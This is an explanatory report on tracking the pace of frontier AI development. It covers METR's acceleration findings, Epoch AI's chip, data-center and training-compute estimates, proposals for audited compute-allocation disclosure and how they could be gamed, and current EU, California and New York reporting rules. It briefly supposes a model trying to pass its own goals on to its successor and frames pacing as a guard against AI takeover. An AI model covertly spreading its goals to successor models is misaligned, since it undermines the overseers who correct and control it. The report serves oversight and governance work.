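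Publication matters because it lets outsiders test the evidence. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the AECI chart with unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2", and within days dprkay had redrawn it in several ways and found a different pattern that also fitted. Outsiders can't test the 80% attributed to AI in this way, although it is the weaker estimate and needs checking more.

In September, Cotra (2026) had made a more general case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors can verify a claim when there is a settled method for testing it, but there is no such method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If researchers see only the evaluators' verdicts, they cannot work out which methods are good or agree on standards. There is also no settled method for measuring how much research progress is due to AI, as the dispute over experiment compute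 shows.

Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) warns that a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from appearing to accelerate. However, a company that wants to avoid new restrictions benefits from appearing to be below its threshold. METR's independence partly protects its conclusions from both pressures, but Anthropic still chose which requests to grant and which evidence the public could read.

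Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than none. Mowshowitz also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that legislators ask for the full report and whatever else the company knows. If Congress kept the material confidential, a second group of experts could examine it without showing competitors how to speed up their research.

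METR's 80% is a subjective judgment, and another team with the same records might have said 50%. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR could repeat the slope estimate every few months with the same index and the same rule for dating models.

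## Tracking chips, data centers and training runs from outside

METR needed Anthropic's permission for everything it saw, but outsiders can estimate the physical inputs to AI without developers' permission or cooperation, using chip makers' accounts and satellite images of data centers. Epoch AI publishes such estimates for chips, data centers, and the compute used to train individual models.

### Counting chips

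Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits the revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price. This method has had one good check, in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch's figures were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low.

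Other chip makers disclose less. Epoch starts from statements by Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its chips, to estimate Google's numbers, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei's. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents based on their peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower. Some of the chips may not be installed yet.

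Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

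Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its speed at arithmetic. Growth in the capacity to run agents may matter more for AI R&D automation, because agents that do research use this capacity.

### Measuring a data center from above

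Analysts can see an AI data center's cooling equipment, backup generators, and electrical substation in satellite images. Companies usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the number of generators and their power.

Epoch AI uses the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

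IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The capacity inferred from a permit document was almost identical.

The next step is to convert power into chips:

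number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

For most chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch multiplies the chip's power draw by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, a 100 MW site holds about 57,000 chips. Analysts often don't know which chips a building contains, so they assume it holds whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, however, was 1,500 MW, far too high for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

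Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, at about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. With an error factor of 1.4, New Carlisle's capacity could be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

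Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

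### Estimating a training run

The compute used to train a model depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so it is well below 100%. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilization. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision now common in training, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds:

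100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 = 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations

An outsider might be able to count the chips from satellite images, but would probably have to guess their utilization and the length of the training run. If utilization could be 25% to 45% and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days, the estimate of training compute ranges from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 9.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

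Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to a December 2026 post by Our World in Data. That is only 1.9 times Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Either the largest runs have recently grown much more slowly than fivefold a year, or larger ones are missing from the data.

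Missing data may be a serious problem. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch classes as notable have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and none is for a model from Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI score in November.

### How soon the estimates arrive

| Quantity | Latest estimate | Uncertainty | When outsiders know |
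|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Factor of about 2 between the ends of most sales intervals | One to three months after the quarter |
| Capacity to run agents | Up 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | Depends on the same sales estimates | About five months after the period |
| Power of the largest data center | 1,037 MW | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | Often a year or more before completion |
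| Compute of the largest known training run | 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations | Factor of 3.6 between the ends of the range in the example above | Up to three months after release, if at all |

The quickest chip estimate was for Google. On November 4, Venkat Somala and Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's chips shipped in the third quarter had twice the total computing power of those shipped in the second quarter.

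Data centers give the most warning of new computing capacity. Epoch AI found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a government could see a large increase coming well before anyone used it to train a model. However, companies can change their plans, and observers can't tell from an empty building when its chips will arrive.

### Why compute does not give the pace

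Chip sales can be a misleading measure of the pace of AI development. After 2023, annual growth in the computing power sold fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, but over roughly the same period, the pace on Epoch's capability index rose from 6 to 14 points a year. This may be partly because developers take time to install chips and train models on them. Developers also learned to get more capability from each operation, particularly through reasoning training.

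This kind of progress is a rise in algorithmic efficiency, another name for the compute efficiency that Chan and colleagues propose tracking. Effective compute combines it with growth in training compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is much harder to estimate than compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that efficiency grows 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

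Even the narrower range is wide enough to make a large difference. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until a government freezes it, while efficiency keeps improving at the same rate as before.

| | Efficiency grows 2-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute before the freeze | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| Yearly growth during the freeze | 2-fold | 6-fold |
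| Share of the old pace that remains | 30% | 53% |
| Total growth over three years of the freeze | 8-fold | 216-fold |

The third row compares logarithms (ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 0.30), on the assumption that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability. The freeze cuts the pace by 70% at the low end and by less than half at the high end, where effective compute still grows more than 200-fold in three years.

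Progress could also accelerate without changing the trend in physical data such as satellite images and chip sales. If efficiency growth rose from 2-fold to 6-fold a year while training compute continued to grow fivefold, the pace would increase by about half (ln 30 ÷ ln 10 = 1.48). METR concluded that something like this had happened at Anthropic, where the pace roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before.

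Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have improved performance by letting models use more compute before answering, so two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do.

### Would slower compute growth slow AI?

The frozen-compute example leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues included this compute in a model of METR's time horizons and concluded that if compute growth slowed, horizon growth would slow in proportion.

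In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves through experiments but becomes harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. When compute grows steadily, the growth rates settle into a simple relationship:

growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Here λ reflects how much extra experimental compute helps research, β how quickly ideas become harder to find, and γ how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the two equations combine into

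growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so ten times as much compute, reached gradually, would make the horizon nearly eight times as long. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. If compute growth halved in this way, a horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14.

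They applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress toward that milestone would come after the slowdown begins.

The forecast depends on γ staying constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted both families quite well over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.91). But the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence. If returns to compute do diminish, a slowdown would cause longer delays, with the predicted delay for a one-week horizon rising from two years to seven.

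The more doubtful assumption is that only compute limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the model, because Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster without needing more chips. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration makes this exclusion harder to accept than it was in 2025, but Tadepalli argues that experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, which would make it easier to accept.

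Data from 2026 fit the model poorly. METR's estimated doubling time fell from 7 months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. For the model to explain this, growth in research compute would have to rise from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Better chips make compute grow faster than spending, but probably not fifteenfold a year. The companies may have moved compute from customers to research, which outsiders can't see, and METR's change of tasks may explain some of the faster horizon growth. Still, the model seems more useful for estimating how much a shortage of compute would slow progress than for detecting an acceleration.

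In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND also consider compute trends useful for forecasting because these trends follow from hardware economics. They expect outsiders to be far less reliable than companies at judging how much AI research has been automated.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Outside estimates can expose false claims. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch published a satellite image that suggested it had not. The site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Musk had overstated the site's capacity, but a government trying to evade a limit would understate its capacity or leave sites off its list.

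Finding such sites is a familiar kind of task for intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with this monitoring. Agencies could look for data centers the same way, and add thermal images, intercepted communications and informants to the public evidence. Even without those, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

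An agency could also compare a country's chip supply with the sites it has declared. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the US. Suppose a country declares sites with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and analysts estimate its total supply at 2 million, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8 million. The undeclared amount could be anywhere from zero to 1.3 million, well above the 760,000 that Epoch estimated for the largest data center in May 2026. Customs records would also miss smuggled chips. An agency could use this comparison to decide whether to search for a hidden site, but not to prove that one existed.

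A large site would be hard to hide from the search that followed, but smaller ones are much easier to miss. Epoch generally tracks sites that will reach at least 100 MW, so a developer with ten 90 MW sites could have nearly as much power as Colossus 2 without any of them meeting that threshold. Some buildings also lack obvious external cooling. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of its chips.

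Coverage has improved but is far from complete. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) included only 10–20% of the world's capacity. By December 2026, Epoch's data-center database covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites were in the US. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze satellite images. A government that wanted to check the estimates would need its own trained analysts.

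### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Even a complete map of data centers would not show how much compute each developer has. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Developers also rent compute from each other, often on secret terms. Epoch lists Anthropic among the users of Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI. A developer could double its compute by renting existing chips, and satellite images would not show the change because it requires no new construction.

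World totals of AI compute can also miss an acceleration in research. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute, so they could speed up their research by taking over a larger share of existing chips while total capacity grew at its usual rate. Estimates for individual companies, such as Epoch's figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, come closer to what a regulator needs, but they cover serving customers as well as research. To separate the two, an outsider would need the company's records of how it divides its compute.

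## Reporting how a company divides its computing power

A chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time, so how a company divides its compute shows how much it puts into research. Anthropic's IPO filing in October 2026 gave outsiders a rough view of this split. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

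In a compute allocation disclosure, a company would regularly publish how much computing power it uses to make models more capable and how much it uses to make them safer. A single figure for research and development does not separate the two. The AI Futures Project calls the report a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) if an outside auditor checks it.

### How research compute affects the pace

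The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relates the pace to research compute with a simple formula:

pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^ε

Research productivity is the progress a company gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as AI models help more with the research. The exponent ε, called the elasticity, determines how much the pace rises with extra compute. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace (4^½ = 2). A company that cut research from 66% to 20% of its compute would slow to 55% of its former pace (√(20 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.55). Other exponents would give quite different results.

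| ε | Pace after quadrupling research compute | Pace after cutting the research share from 66% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times as fast | 70% of the old pace |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 55% |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 38% |
| 1 | 4 times | 30% |

Gan assumed the value of ½ rather than estimating it from data. It is close to the 0.45 in Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speedups, but neither number comes from observing a frontier company work under a cap.

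A smaller research share also delays progress by less than one might expect, because total compute keeps growing. Gan's scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With half of all compute going to capability research and total compute doubling every six months, this takes 18 months. For other research shares,

months = 12 × log₂(1 + √(50% ÷ share) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1))

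The 12 appears because the square root of research compute doubles every 12 months. At a 25% share, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and the period lasts 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore lengthens the period by only about four months.

Percentages alone can mislead for the same reason. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and now spends close to $40 billion a year. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year and it cut its research share from 66% to 20%, its research compute would return to its old level in about ten months. A regulator would need the total number of chip-hours as well as the split.

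There is also some evidence that research needs less compute than the formula suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cataloged 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year could keep up with that doubling even if it gave research only a small, fixed share of its compute. But the catalog covers only pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which may need experiments that use more compute.

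Even a perfect record of compute would not measure research productivity. In Gan's scenario, productivity rises tenfold over the period, so the pace would also rise tenfold if research compute stayed constant. Regulators would therefore still need capability scores.

### From a log to a published report

Lifland's case for VCAD, published on November 10, 2026, left most of the procedure open. A week later, two colleagues at the AI Futures Project filled it in with *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Their procedure starts with a database of everything a company runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets. For customer work, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the data is later used for training. It also keeps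 a transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store one.

The log entries also have to link to each other, because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If an agent launches an experiment, the agent's entry links to the experiment's entry and vice versa, so an auditor can trace jobs from one to the next.

The company next converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it uses a million hours on H100s to serve customers and a million hours on Google's TPUv7 chips for research. Research accounts for half the hours but, at Epoch's ratio of 2.3 H100s to one TPUv7, about 70% of the compute (2.3 ÷ 3.3). A ratio based on memory instead of peak speed could give a different split, so Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

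AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, the production and filtering of training data, training itself, and staff use of AI models for these purposes. Some inference therefore counts as capabilities work. Reinforcement learning, for example, involves a lot of inference that is done for research rather than for customers.

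Some chips are idle at any given moment because they are spares, are down for repair or have only just arrived. The company has to estimate this idle compute so that its figures add up to the total. With 100,000 identical chips, it has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the remaining 2.4 million, about 7%, should be idle time. If some of that time wasn't idle, the log is incomplete.

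The company might publish the resulting split every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabeled projects used 10% of the compute in this category, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one. If they used 1%, the chance would be only 26% for each report. Somebody would also have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's own description.

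Finally, a third party audits the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework covered by California's SB 53 and moving as soon as possible to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this to lead to a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and a board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

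### What a disclosure might look like

Dean and Larsen give an example of a split without pacing and another after a company has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
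| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative, and no company has reported them. One caption describes the 2% in the second row as part of the 19% for customers, but the column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. The row's 1% in the other column is what remains after subtracting the other rows from 100%. Dean and Larsen add this row to capabilities R&D, which gives totals of 66% before pacing and 20% after. Anthropic's real accounts broadly agree with the first column, since research takes most of the compute and customers take less than a third.

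*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a post by the same pair on the AI Futures Project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by a year. Gan's formula gives 25.4 months for a 15% share, a delay of only about seven months. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they start from different shares and cover different periods, but they show how much the estimated delay depends on the model. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

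### Where the record could be wrong

Much safety research also makes models more useful. A company could reasonably count an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably as either safety or capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. They argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with the compute it classifies as non-capabilities.

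Their broad definition of capabilities work helps with that, but it could also discourage safety research. Under a cap, safety research that also improves capabilities has to compete with training runs for the same allowance, and a company may drop it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, and call for standards that reduce gaming without discouraging companies from managing risk. A broad definition meets the first of these aims better than the second.

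In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed avoiding the problem by requiring companies to publish the research they do with a set share of their compute. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. It would therefore have less reason to do so, and an auditor would mostly have to check that it had published the work. The group would start with about 5% of compute, so that little would be lost even if all of it went to capabilities research, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

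Classification errors matter most when the cap is tight. If a company reports 20% but really uses 30%, its pace under Gan's formula is √(30 ÷ 20) = 1.22 times the pace calculated from the reported share. For a company that reports 66%, the same ten-point error means the pace is only 7% higher than calculated.

Some customer work is hard to classify because nobody keeps a record of its content. Business customers often pay for zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not store what they send or receive. The auditor can still see the account, the model and the number of tokens, but cannot read the transcript to check the company's description of the work. Billing records might help to confirm that the account belongs to a real customer, but not what the customer used the model for, which matters if the customer is itself doing AI research.

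The log may also be accurate but incomplete. Lifland divides verification into checking that the compute an auditor can see follows the declared split, and checking that there is no other compute. Because developers rent capacity, the auditor can't rely on counting the chips in their buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, including what they rent. An auditor could compare a declared total with these estimates, but outside chip counts are so uncertain that this would probably reveal only a large omission. Dean and Larsen also propose that companies state explicitly that they are not using outside compute for undeclared research, so that an omission becomes a false statement.

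Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat. They also worry about conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders. With additional auditing measures, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under this pressure. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, and its pace would be 14% higher than the report implied. This accuracy would be enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but not one from 25% to 20%.

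The 6% figure is an estimate based on argument rather than a trial. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. Auditors may also struggle to keep up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Counting chip-hours should be easier than evaluating a model, but determining the purpose of a new kind of experiment requires much the same expertise.

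### Can a pacing plan do without it?

Lifland argues that nearly all pacing plans need VCAD unless they switch the chips off, but calls the group's confidence in these arguments medium. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't mention compute, but to verify it, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs use the new model. The auditor would also have to check that nobody does the research through the public version of a model and brings back the results, and that no chips are missing from the record.

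Lifland wants to slow the improvement of methods as well as delay training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits for approval, unused improvements accumulate. These could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, or another country could steal them in the meantime. Regulators could slow this research by limiting the compute used for experiments. To enforce the limit, they would need records of how companies allocate their compute.

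The AI Futures Project's August post gave four options for a government that wants to control how fast its own companies develop AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe under each option.

| Option | The group's example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
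| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies classify compute, and what they publish |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months ago | Which model the researchers use |
| Limit on risk | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk, as outside assessors judge it |

The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest, then move to either minimum shares or older models, and eventually to a limit on risk. It expects that the rule on older models would slow progress less than minimum shares would at first, but more later, when AI does more of the research.

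A limit on risk depends least on compute records. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would combine their estimates. A company with good safeguards could then go faster. A company that caught a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a compute cap would only slow the work. Most of the extra time gained from a fixed research share also comes early, when models are less capable and the time is less valuable. More generally, Gan writes that an allocation rule fixes the delay but leaves the risk uncertain, and a limit on risk does the reverse.

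But a limit of 1% a month would be hard to apply because, as Cotra noted, there is no settled method for measuring such a risk. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. Chip-hour counts are harder to manipulate. The assessors would also need to know when a company was using AI to do AI research, which the logs record. So risk assessment could replace a compute cap, but it would probably still use compute records.

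Staff interviews could replace much of the auditing. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government imposed harsh penalties. This would be cheaper than checking millions of log entries. It should work well against a violation that many employees would notice, but less well when only a few people know or when researchers honestly disagree about whether a project counts as safety work.

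Interviewers would still need a declared split to ask about. Lifland's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the records and their verification, which most of the alternatives also rely on in some form. The claim is weaker for publication, and Lifland concedes that the split does not strictly have to be public. The case for publishing it is that competitors and voters could see whether a company was keeping its word, and other companies might follow. Agreements between countries would have to rely more on hardware-based checks, because neither side would trust the other's auditors or employees.

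### What developers have offered

Anthropic has taken a partial step toward this kind of reporting. On September 17, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three public measurements and includes a snapshot of each from inside the company. They are compute allocation, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could be a critical lever for pacing. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, who would monitor measurements like these and so could become the auditors that VCAD requires.

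Reporting the split does not commit Anthropic to changing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Gan's model gives some support for that condition, because when one company cuts its research share to the level that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its research share.

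Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission can request more information before Anthropic sells shares, and that Anthropic's filing will set a precedent for other AI companies. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it compute. At the start of November, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each of them or filed the contracts. An outsider would need both the payment amounts and the contracts to check a declared compute total.

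## What the law already requires, and what governments need

Securities law requires Anthropic to describe its computing costs in order to protect people who buy shares. Laws written for frontier AI protect the public from catastrophes, so the reports they require are mostly about risk. Regulators can learn something about the pace of AI development from these reports, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

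### What regulators receive today

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the US federal government does not regulate frontier model development. The European Union, California and New York do, and all three use training compute to decide which models their laws cover.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
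| To whom | The EU AI Office | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What, and when | Notice within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold or will; technical documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay | A safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report at each release; a summary of risks from internal use every three months; incidents within 15 days | A safety framework; a report at each release; incidents within 72 hours |
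| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU AI Office can calculate how fast a developer's training compute is growing. The AI Act requires developers to document how many operations each model took to train and how long the training lasted, and to give the office these documents on request. If a company's largest model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations one year and 6 × 10²⁶ the next, its training compute tripled. The public lacks these figures for many leading models, so the office could know much more than outsiders. But it would still not know the pace of AI development, which can rise without faster growth in training compute, as it did at Anthropic.

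The notice that a model has reached the threshold is less useful. Epoch's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 94 times the EU threshold, so a notice does not distinguish a frontier model from one that is years behind. Most of the duties also apply only to models on the EU market, so the office may learn little about a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates are the closest the rules come to a forecast of the pace, and they come from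 the people with the best data. However, each company defines its own tiers, so the office can't easily combine the estimates into a rate for the whole frontier.

The most useful requirement in California's SB 53 for measuring the pace of AI development is the summary of risks from internal use, because it covers unreleased models and is due every three months. That would be often enough to follow a trend if each summary contained the same measurement, but SB 53 does not require a score. A company could describe the risk as low four times in a row while its research sped up. Even an honest summary can leave out a lot, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did.

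At each release, California and New York require companies to report the release date and summarize their risk assessments. Neither law requires them to report when their own staff began using the model, although the measured pace depends on that date. Incident reports cannot replace capability scores, since the number of incidents may rise only because more people use the models or companies get better at noticing incidents.

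### The gap over automated research

IFP lists five categories of information that would help policymakers and the public understand automated AI research:

1. General capabilities and the science of AI, such as how much reinforcement learning contributes to progress.
2. AI's skill at research work, from debugging code to choosing hypotheses and setting a team's direction.
3. What each company is doing, such as how much compute it spends on experiments designed by AI and by people, and how fast its models are improving.
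4. How each company manages the risks of automation, and what has gone wrong.
5. The documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave.

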